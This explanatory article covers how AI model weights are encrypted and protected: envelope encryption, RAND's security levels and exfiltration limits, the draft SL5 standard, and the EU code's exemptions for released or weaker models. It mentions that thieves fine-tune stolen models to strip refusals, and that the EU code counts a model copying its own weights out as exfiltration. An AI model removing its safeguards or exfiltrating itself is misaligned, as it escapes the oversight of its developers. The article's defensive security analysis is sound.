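# Encrypting AI model weights, and the exceptions for models that are released or delivered

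## What encrypting a model's weights does and does not do

A trained AI model is stored as a set of files full of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives good outputs, and the final values hold most of what the training achieved. Anyone who can read the files and knows the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) can run the model without its developer. Encryption scrambles the files so that only someone with the secret key can read them. Security standards call for AI developers to encrypt weights both in storage and during transfer.

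Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and others install them on a customer's machines or inside a phone app. People outside the company then need working weights, which they can't have if the file stays encrypted. Rules on encryption therefore include limits and exceptions. Whether these make sense depends on what encryption achieves.

### Why a copy is enough

RAND (2024), a research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect frontier models, meaning those that match or beat the best of their day. It argues for guarding the weights above all else, largely because training a comparable model from scratch is so expensive. A rival would need data, good algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of processor that does most AI work). It also cites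 reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A thief with the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture and the computing to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

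While a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, ban an account or withdraw the model, but it also loses these controls over a stolen copy running elsewhere. The thief can change the model by training it further on a fairly small set of examples, a method people use to stop models from refusing dangerous requests. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall the copy.

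Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. As RAND points out, an engineer can memorise an architecture, and many engineers need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. Weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot, and most people who use a model at work don't need unrestricted read access to its files.

### At rest, in transit, in use

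Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Weights are at rest when they are stored on a disk or backup tape, in transit when they move between devices, and in use when a processor has loaded them into memory and is computing with them.

Weights at rest are usually encrypted with AES-256-GCM. AES is a standard cipher, 256 is the length of its key in bits, and GCM is a way of applying the cipher that also detects changes to the encrypted data. Weights in transit are usually protected by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Two machines use it to check identity, agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything that passes between them. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies, recommends encrypting weights at rest and using the latest version of TLS for data in transit.

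Weights are harder to protect while in use. An ordinary processor multiplies unencrypted numbers, so the machine has to hold the weights in readable form at some point. Some newer hardware reduces this exposure with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator.

### Envelope encryption, step by step

Encrypting a file moves the problem to the key. If the key lies on the same disk as the file, a thief takes both. Large organisations handle this with envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and another key encrypts the first. The procedure that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents for its own service would go like this for a model:

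1. A server that is about to store the weights requests a data key from a key management system, a service that creates, stores, releases and revokes keys separately from the data they protect.
2. The system generates a data key and returns two versions of it: a plain one, and one that it has encrypted under a master key. The master key stays where it is.
3. The server encrypts the weights with the plain data key, then erases that key from its memory.
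4. The server stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights. This is safe, because neither is readable without the master key.
5. Later, a server that has to run the model sends the encrypted data key to the key management system and requests decryption. The system checks the server's identity and permissions, and returns the plain key.
6. The server decrypts the weights into memory and starts work.

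Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* advises customers to generate data keys locally and store the master keys, which it calls key encryption keys, centrally. It also recommends generating a new data key every time they write data and never using the same key for two users' data. Separate keys matter for a developer with several customers because a key leaked from one customer can't decrypt another's data.

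Using two keys is partly a convenience, because a developer who replaces the master key has to re-encrypt only a short data key, not terabytes of weights. The larger benefit is control over access. Every server that needs to read the stored weights has to go through one service, where the developer can log or refuse the request. If the developer disables the master key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, wherever it is, unless somebody has already kept the unencrypted data key or the decrypted weights.

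The master key must also be stored securely. The NSA's guidance is to keep encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that does its cryptography internally, so the keys never need to leave it in plain form. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a similar but much smaller device, a chip or processor component in an individual computer. It can hold a key and release it only if the computer has started up with the expected software. Cloud services can apply a similar test remotely. According to AWS's *GenerateDataKey* documentation, a server can send an attestation, a signed report from the hardware on what it is running, and receive a data key that only the attested environment can decrypt.

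The statement "our weights are encrypted at rest" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the protection depends on who can have the weights decrypted and under what conditions. Google Cloud's *default encryption* covers all the data that Google stores, with keys that Google owns and manages, so a developer who uploads a model there has encrypted it at rest without doing anything else. This protects against someone who steals a disk. It does little against someone who logs in with an employee's password, because the storage system automatically decrypts files for any account that has permission to read them.

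### One terabyte and thirty-two bytes

If a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (1 byte), its weights fill 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1 terabyte.

AES-GCM cannot encrypt a one-terabyte model file as a single message. It processes a message in 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, which limits each message to about 2<sup>32</sup> blocks, or 68.7 gigabytes (64 GiB). The file therefore needs at least 15 separately encrypted pieces. Each piece must have its own nonce, a number that the software never reuses with the same key because a repeat can expose the contents. Each piece also gets a 16-byte tag that reveals tampering. With the usual 12-byte nonces, the overhead for the whole model is 15 × 28 = 420 bytes.

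Slowness is also a weak reason to leave weights of this size unencrypted on disk. Assuming one processor core encrypts 2 gigabytes per second, it would finish the terabyte in 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. Fifteen cores with one piece each would need about 35 seconds, if the disks could keep up. In practice, engineers would probably cut the file into much smaller pieces so that many machines could load their own parts at once.

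Encryption reduces what the developer has to keep secret from a terabyte of weights to a 256-bit key. The key is only 32 bytes, and fits on a slip of paper as 64 characters. With 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities, nobody is going to guess it, but its small size makes it easier to steal unnoticed. RAND counts the size of the weights as a defence because a monitoring system can notice a terabyte leaving a network, which is not true of 32 bytes. An attacker who already has the encrypted file, perhaps from a neglected backup, needs to steal only the key. This is a good reason to keep master keys inside hardware that will not export them, and to continue restricting access to the encrypted files.

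### What encryption leaves open

The most common problem is probably stolen credentials. A key management system releases a key to whoever presents the right identity, and a request made with a stolen password or access token can look just like a genuine one. The NSA's guidance therefore pairs encryption with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication and monitoring for fraudulent logins. If an attacker gets into an employee's account, whether encryption still protects the weights depends on those measures.

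Authorised insiders are a harder version of the same problem because their credentials are real. Some people have to be able to load the model, repair the servers and change the permissions. A developer can reduce the number of such people, require two of them to approve a sensitive step, and give everyone else an interface through which they can use the model without reading its files. RAND recommends such interfaces, which resist copying. Encryption supports these controls by making access to the weights depend on a key, but it cannot prevent misuse by someone who is authorised to use that key.

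A hosted model that serves customers around the clock always has a readable copy of its weights in some server's memory. An attacker who takes control of that server can read the weights from memory, so encrypting the disk does not stop them.

Finally, a competitor can imitate some of a model's abilities without touching its files, by sending it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. RAND includes this kind of imitation among the threats it considers, alongside theft and copying. The imitator still has to pay for a training run, and ends up with different weights and usually a worse model. Encrypting the original weights does not prevent this imitation, because the answers have to be readable to the people who asked.

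### Who holds a usable key

The effect of these limits depends on how a developer distributes a model. The simplest way to see the difference is to identify who can decrypt the weights.

With a hosted model, the developer holds the weights and the key, sometimes together with its cloud provider. Users send text over a network and get text back, so they never need either. The standard advice to encrypt the files, secure the master key and monitor requests fits this case.

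A delivered model runs on equipment that a customer, licensee or device owner controls. The developer can encrypt the files in transit and in storage, but the equipment has to decrypt them to run the model. A usable key is therefore on that equipment at least temporarily, and whoever has full control of the equipment can in principle extract the key or the decrypted weights. The developer can make extraction difficult with protected hardware, withhold the key from a machine that fails a check, or forbid extraction by contract. How much of a hosted model's protection a delivered model keeps depends on how well these measures work.

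Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without a decryption key. The developer may still send the download over TLS and sign the files so that users can detect a tampered copy, but the weights are no longer secret. RAND concludes that securing specific copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and its study excludes such models.

### Exemptions and exceptions

RAND's exclusion limits the scope of a study. The same exclusion written into a binding rule is an exemption, which means the rule does not apply to the excluded models. An exception is a recorded and approved departure from a rule that does apply. People use the two words loosely, which can obscure whether a model falls outside a rule or has approval to depart from it.

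A rule might require all weights to be encrypted at rest, except those that the developer has already published. A company that puts a model on a public download site would be exempt for that model, without having to explain or file anything. If the same company kept an unreleased model on an old test cluster whose storage cannot encrypt, it would be breaking the rule unless someone with authority approved an exception. The approval should preferably be in writing, with a reason and an expiry date. It would normally also name a compensating control, which is another safeguard that meets the rule's aim. Here that might be a locked room, no network connection and a guard on the door.

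An exemption for published weights does not yet cover a model that a company plans to publish next month, because its weights are still secret. Delivered models do not fit an exemption for open models either, since their weights are on someone else's equipment but are not public. A rule written for hosted models may also require things that the developer cannot do on that equipment, so one would expect many exceptions for delivered models.

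### Recorded transfers and the findings of late 2026

An eavesdropper can record weights encrypted in transit and decrypt them later, once the encryption can be broken. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes this approach, "harvest now, decrypt later", for identity checks, and it works the same way for weights. The weak point is the start of a TLS connection, when two machines with no shared secret agree on one using public-key cryptography, often based on elliptic curves. They then encrypt the bulk of the data with a cipher such as AES. An eavesdropper who later breaks the agreement step can recover the temporary key and read the whole recording. Gongora recalls in *Digital security* that most people expected the break to come from quantum computers some time in the 2030s.

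On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain problems involving lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks do, and that even those are far from feasible. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and encouraged them to combine schemes based on different mathematics.

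The other announcement concerns cryptography now in use. On 2 December, US agencies revealed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses. They have not published the details, but they moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Gongora reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says the AI companies briefed him, told people to assume that anything using RSA (another public-key system) or elliptic curves is affected.

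NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It wants organisations to move to them faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems. According to Biometric Update, NIST also plans to retire the older algorithms sooner but has given no new dates.

As far as outsiders can tell, this changes little for stored weights. Envelope encryption as AWS describes it uses a symmetric master key, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, and it doesn't use RSA or elliptic curves. AI has also been applied to AES. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on a specialist site, describes an improved attack from July 2026 that reaches 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling in AES-128 (AES-256 has 14) and needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages.

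The exposed cases are transfers protected only by TLS with the older key agreement, and recorded exchanges with a key management system in which a plaintext data key crossed the network. A developer can prevent much of this exposure by encrypting the weights before sending them and sending the key over a post-quantum connection.

A recording of encrypted model weights loses value faster than most secrets do, because newer models surpass the recorded one. Recorded biometric data keeps its value for as long as the person lives, since a face or fingerprint cannot be replaced after a breach. GPT-4 was one of RAND's examples of a costly frontier model in 2024, but far better models should be available in the 2030s, and it is hard to imagine a government using a scarce code-breaking machine to decrypt a recording of GPT-4 then. The eavesdropper also has to capture and store about a terabyte per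 model without being sure that it is the right one.

This is reassuring only if recorded transfers stay unreadable for a long time. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the British agency's chief technology officer would not say whether the new threat involves quantum computers. If it does not, someone who recorded a transfer might be able to decrypt it while the model is still in use, and migrating to new encryption later would not protect transfers already recorded.

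## RAND's security levels and the standards built on them

The 2024 RAND study organized its advice on protecting weights into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which are now commonly used to assess AI developers' security. The EU's code of practice for AI developers refers to RAND's work, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* describes a December 2026 report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Every level requires encryption, but the levels barely address delivering a model to a customer before SL5.

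### How RAND built the levels

Of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six national security officials, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and a search of published cases, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors. They range from cracking passwords to bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. RAND included a method if it found a real case of its use, if several experts vouched for cases that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented considered the method new but likely.

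RAND first sorted attackers into five categories by their people, time and money. Each security level is the protection a developer needs against one category.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
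| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND put insiders at SL3 alongside crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment. It did so even though a disgruntled employee lacks the ten people and million dollars that RAND assumes a syndicate has.

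The experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. The scores run from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). For example, according to RAND's press release (2024), an amateur scores 1 and the most capable state scores 5 for finding and exploiting a known type of weakness in a model's machine-learning software.

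RAND used these scores to help assign each defence to a security level. A defence goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. Bribery scored 1 for the two weakest attacker categories and 4 for the third, so by this rule defences against it start at SL3. Getting a trained spy hired scored 1 for the first three categories, so defences against that start at SL4. The scores are rough, since most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. RAND also adjusted the levels in several rounds of consultation.

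### The encryption requirement, level by level

At SL1, the developer encrypts weights with a key of at least 128 bits, in storage and when they cross an untrusted network such as the internet. RAND labels this "best effort".

SL2 raises the key length to 256 bits and, more importantly, requires the developer to keep all keys in a key management system and to require authentication for any use of them. An intruder who gets around the file permissions therefore still has to get past the encryption. The developer may not send unencrypted weights over public or unencrypted channels, and must keep them on servers and off laptops. Researchers can still make extra copies on the internal network if every copy meets the same requirements.

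Above SL2, RAND's security levels restrict who can decrypt the weights and where, because a better-funded attacker would target the people and machines that can use the key. They don't call for a longer key.

At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and employees cannot add another on their own. Machines that hold weights or keys are not used for less secure work or shared with other organisations, whereas cloud machines often are shared. No third-party service has access to the weights. Even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read the whole file can copy it.

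SL4 adds a trusted execution environment (TEE), which generates the encryption key and never releases it. The TEE runs only signed code that the developer has specified and audited in advance. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the response. Even an administrator with full control of the server should then be unable to steal the key. RAND qualified the requirement with "when available" because in mid-2024 TEEs for GPUs were new and lacked the protection against physical attacks that SL4 requires.

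Read literally, this is stricter than having a key management system release a key to a server that passes attestation, since then the key also exists outside the server. If each TEE has a key that no other machine knows, the developer cannot send the same encrypted file to all of them, and must instead send the weights to each TEE over some other protected channel for the TEE to encrypt again.

At SL5, RAND wanted a running model's weights, and not just the key, to stay inside a specialised device similar to a hardware security module. The device would run and fine-tune the model but have no way to output it. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. SL5 also rules out any recovery system for keys, so a developer that loses a key can never decrypt the data.

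### Why the higher levels limit outgoing data

Encryption cannot stop some people, such as an authorised researcher or an intruder using that researcher's account, so SL3 also restricts what they can get out of the machine. One option is to offer only narrow functions, such as taking in text and returning text. Another is a sealed room with an isolated network. The third is to let researchers run any code on a server that can send out very little data.

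RAND's example for the third option is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. That allows 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent of a 1-terabyte model, which is below RAND's suggested ceiling of 1 percent a year. A thief who used the whole allowance would need about 285 years to copy the model.

The real margin is smaller, because a thief might keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a decent model, and part of some models may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their full size. A terabyte model would then count as 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than 28 years to steal at 400 kilobytes an hour.

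RAND also suggests a looser alternative, a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. This is harder to defend. A single researcher who used the full quota would take out 12 gigabytes a year, already above the 1 percent ceiling for a terabyte model. A limit on the total matters more than a limit on each person, because one person would need more than eight years to collect 100 gigabytes, while 50 people working together, or one intruder controlling all 50 accounts, would need two months.

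SL4 limits the total data that can leave the protected machines over a network to perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. Hardware, such as a low-bandwidth cable, enforces the limit. RAND says that setting the figure accurately needs more research.

The experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views of the effect on legitimate work are plausible, depending on how many servers share a limit. Five percent of a terabyte is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second, which allows 400 tokens a second at roughly four bytes of text per token. That might be enough for one server, but it would be far too little for a data centre that serves the public through a single limit. The approach also depends on models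 being large, and RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

Limits of this kind cannot accommodate the delivery of a model to a new site, because an authorised transfer moves all of the weights, usually within hours. A connection fast enough for that would also let a thief steal them just as quickly. Sending a full copy therefore requires its own channel and a separate decision.

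### Approving a full copy

RAND's SL3 requires several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each instance of copying the full weights. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance. The developer monitors and records the copying. RAND would also limit the ability to make copies to 20 people.

Suppose a developer needs two copies of a model at a new data centre. The approvers sign off on two copies for that site. If engineers later want a third, they have to ask again, even though the site and the model are the same.

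A developer that follows this procedure is complying with SL3, so the procedure is not strictly an exception. It still has much of what an exception process should have: named people take responsibility, the permission covers a set number of copies, and there is something to check afterwards. RAND does not ask for a written reason or an expiry date, and a developer that adapts the procedure for deliveries should probably add both.

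RAND's examples are a new data centre and a duplicate of a production model. Its wording also requires the approved copies to stay within the developer's access control system. A second data centre can easily meet this condition, but a customer's server can do so only if the developer continues to control access to it.

### Where a customer's site fits

RAND considered five environments in which developers need to protect models: training, research, internal use, public access over a network, and on-premises deployment, "where a separate organization runs the model independently". The last is the case of a delivered model, and RAND says very little more about it. Appendix B, which describes the measures in detail, mentions on-premises deployment only at SL5, where RAND expects it to use the same specialised devices as every other production use. Appendix C, which summarises the measures by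 level and type, has no separate list for customer sites.

Read literally, none of the levels from SL1 to SL4 fits an ordinary on-premises delivery, which gives a third party, the customer, full administrator rights over the server. SL1 calls for employees to keep sensitive data on the organisation's own devices, networks and cloud instances. SL2 limits access to relevant employees. SL3 rules out access by any third-party service, and SL4 bars third parties from ever having access to the weights or the protected machines.

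A reasonable reply is that RAND allows a developer to use a cloud provider at SL3, as long as the network and machines are dedicated to sensitive work. The cloud provider is also a third party and owns the building, so owning the hardware can't by itself count as access to the weights. SL3 also requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, and a contract could hold a customer to the same condition.

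The reply does not work for the case RAND defines, in which the customer runs the model independently. It works if the customer only houses a locked machine that the developer alone can administer, but even that is a problem at SL4, because the customer's staff would have to stay out of the room containing the machine.

RAND counts delivered models as in scope but wrote the measures for SL3 and SL4 with the developer's own sites in mind. To claim SL3 for a delivered model, a developer would have to identify each measure that the customer's site doesn't meet and show that another control serves the same purpose. The result would be a list of exceptions with compensating controls, and RAND provides no process for approving such a list.

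Published models need no such list, because securing one copy of them is pointless and RAND leaves them out of its study. RAND says the decision to publish a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access to it, but does not say which models a developer should publish.

### What the experts disputed, and what the levels are for

The interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over details, such as whether to add or remove a few measures. Their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were much more fundamental. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

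They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's figures for SL3 look like a compromise. Up to 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies.

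There was overwhelming agreement that computing inside trusted execution environments is the right next step for protecting weights. Encryption therefore has broad support at both ends of the scale, from ordinary encrypted storage to keys that never leave the hardware. The measures that limit staff and outgoing data are more contested, though they are the ones that deal with people who already have access.

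RAND calls the levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wants security teams to use them as a reference and adapt them. RAND thinks companies that follow very flexible frameworks can end up with wildly different ideas of what good security requires, while very detailed frameworks can draw attention away from a company's particular needs. It made its levels fairly detailed but not binding.

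As a result, a developer that leaves out one of the 2024 measures breaks no rule and needs no permission, but it also has no approved exception to show a customer or regulator who asks about the gap. If a company writes "we will meet SL3" into a contract or policy, the level becomes binding, and the company has to write its own rules for exceptions.

### The SL3 framework of August 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is much closer to a standard. Published on 25 August, it contains 262 security controls against organised crime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company could phase them in within six to 12 months. In its 2024 press release, RAND had named only seven priorities, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people authorised to access them and TEEs. It said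 that developers could achieve all seven within a year but had not widely done so.

RAND adapted the 262 controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, which the organisation specifies. An AI developer could specify "making a full copy of the weights", and an assessor could then check whether two people had approved each copy.

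This format should make exceptions easier to handle, because someone who compares a customer's site with a list of separate controls can say exactly which ones it fails and which safeguard replaces each. This is harder with the 2024 benchmarks, where a single measure may run to several paragraphs of advice and alternatives. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to another kind of secret, the methods behind a model, with 44 attack vectors and its own five levels.

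### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest level, in March 2026. It builds on the same NIST catalogue. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a project within a US non-profit, with participants from AI companies, national security, data centres and chip makers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

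It describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and every system that works directly with their weights. Each enclave is at a single site and runs only code that has been tested and digitally signed, so researchers can't use it to try things out. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails.

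Enclaves may not connect to one another directly over a network. Any transfer too large for the bandwidth limit, such as a full copy of the weights, has to leave on encrypted physical media, which people can count, lock up and escort. The draft also requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them a custodian from the most strictly vetted group of staff. One way to enforce this is to split the cryptographic secret between them.

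Compliance could be very difficult for companies that train a single model across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They raise the possibility of synchronising once a day by carrying drives between sites, and ask for better suggestions.

Outside the enclaves, the wider SL5 network can link several sites. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. If one device has faulty firmware or mishandles its keys, the other still protects the data. The second device does not help if both rely on the same broken algorithm, which has become a more pressing worry since the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026. A careful buyer would now also check that the two devices use different mathematics to agree on keys.

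Thiergart and colleagues require enclave traffic that leaves a secured area to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even though it is already encrypted. The usual rules for US classified facilities require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

The draft allows substitutes for a few of its requirements. If a company can't find enough different suppliers for a component, it must reduce the risk in some other way. It must apply compensating controls to staff who start work before their vetting is complete. The bandwidth limit relies on a model being much larger than the output people need from it, and if it isn't, the company must find an alternative.

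None of these provisions helps with delivery, because the draft covers only development, training and internal use. Its main example is a company close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company decides which models count as "covered". If it wanted to install a covered model at a customer's site, it would have to take the weights out of the SL5 network, and the draft has no controls for that copy.

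A newer RAND design comes closer to serving outside users. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, still saw no facility that could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states, and proposed starting with small government-backed sites that would run models but not train them from scratch. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, sets out a design for facilities that run trained models at SL5 and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them today. The facilities would use data diodes, which let information through in only one direction, and rely on mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly.

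A government could perhaps use such a building for secure on-premises deployment, where the weights stay inside and officials receive only the model's answers. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a poor fit for an ordinary company that wants a model on its own servers, because the software is fixed, connections are limited and few people may enter.

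## The European code of practice and the US export rule: duties that stop at published weights

RAND's levels bind only the developers that adopt them. The European Union and the United States both have official rules on securing weights, and both exempt weights that anyone can download and secret models that are weaker than the best public one. The US announced that it was withdrawing its rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so the European code matters more in practice.

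### The legal standing of the EU code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity, but it does not define "adequate". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), completed in July 2025, does so for companies that choose to sign it. It sets out ten commitments on safety and security, and Commitment 6 covers protecting the weights.

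These commitments cover only models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This part of the code generally does not apply to a company that only builds a product on somebody else's model.

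Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act, although Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way. Regulators can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code alone.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

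Each signatory sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers that its defences should stop. These must include insiders and a group of outsiders almost identical to the crime syndicates in RAND's SL3, except that their budget is given in euros instead of dollars. The third draft of the code, from March 2025, set SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum. The final version mentions RAND's 2024 study only as an example of guidance that providers might compare their measures with. Signatories therefore have more freedom to choose their defences against essentially the same attacker.

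### What Appendix 4.2 requires

Appendix 4.2 lists six objectives for protecting "unreleased" weights, each with a measure for achieving it:

1. To account for every copy, the provider keeps a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where the weights are stored.
2. To prevent copying to devices it does not manage, the provider controls access on every device that stores weights and sets up alerts for such copying.
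3. To protect weights in transit and at rest, it encrypts them with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).
4. To protect temporary copies, it decrypts weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.
5. To protect weights in use, it runs them in attested trusted execution environments (TEEs), "as appropriate".
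6. To keep intruders away from the machines, it admits only the staff who need to be there and regularly inspects the sites for unauthorised people and devices.

The encryption measure requires 256-bit security, which is stricter than requiring a 256-bit key. AES-256 meets the requirement. The elliptic-curve key agreement in many TLS connections uses 256-bit numbers but offers only about 128 bits of security, because the best published attacks take roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. A provider that relied on such a connection alone would fall below the required level. Encrypting the files before sending them would help here too, if the key were sent through a stronger channel.

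Keeping keys on a TPM suits a single server better than a large company with a central hardware security module. The module is usually safer, but the TPM is the device on the list, so a careful provider would explain why it used a module instead.

The rule about memory prohibits keeping a decrypted copy of the weights on a server's local disk. The copy would let the server restart faster, but it would remain on the disk even without power.

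The words "as appropriate" qualify encryption as well as TEEs, even though the same clause requires weights to be "always encrypted". According to the glossary, a measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Inconvenience alone would therefore be a poor reason to leave a strong model unencrypted. The phrase probably gives providers more discretion over TEEs than over encryption, since TEEs may require new servers. Providers may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, for example by encrypting it from the start of training and adding TEEs later.

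### Three ways out

The first exempts a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The exemption covers everything in the commitment, including encryption, background checks on staff and protection against sabotage.

A provider does not have to apply for this exemption. The code also does not specifically require a justification for it in the Model Report, the document on risks and safeguards that a provider gives to the EU's AI Office when it puts a model on the market. But a provider must keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so it would be wise for the provider to record which open model it chose for the comparison, which tests it used and when it ran them.

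Under the second exception, a provider must protect a model's weights only until they are publicly available for download or securely deleted. Deletion has to include every copy, since a forgotten backup tape can still be stolen. The registry is therefore still useful at the end of a model's life.

The third is substitution, which applies to models that remain covered. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for instance because of how its organisation or equipment is set up. Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to justify the alternative in the Model Report. This resembles an exception with a compensating control, but it needs no prior approval. The AI Office receives the justification and can challenge it.

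Substitutions have no expiry date either, but the code requires regular reviews. A provider normally updates the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour have not changed or a better model is about to replace them. At least once a year, the provider also assesses how well it has followed its own safety framework, including where it departed from the framework and why.

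The duty to protect weights begins during development, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A provider could therefore use a substitute for months of training before explaining it to the AI Office, and might never have to explain it if it abandons the model. Customers may never learn about the substitute, because the public version of a Model Report is only a summary and can omit details that would weaken security.

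### Five days to report a theft

Commitment 9 requires a provider to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. Exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so a provider cannot wait for proof that a copy was taken. It also includes a model copying its own weights out.

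The first report covers what happened, which model was involved, who was harmed and what the provider is doing about it. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The provider records in the report anything it does not yet know.

The exemption for weaker models applies only to Commitment 6. Under the code, a provider with an exempt model may leave its weights unencrypted but must still report their theft within five days.

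### One provider in four situations

Suppose that a company called Alder has signed the code and has two general-purpose models with systemic risk.

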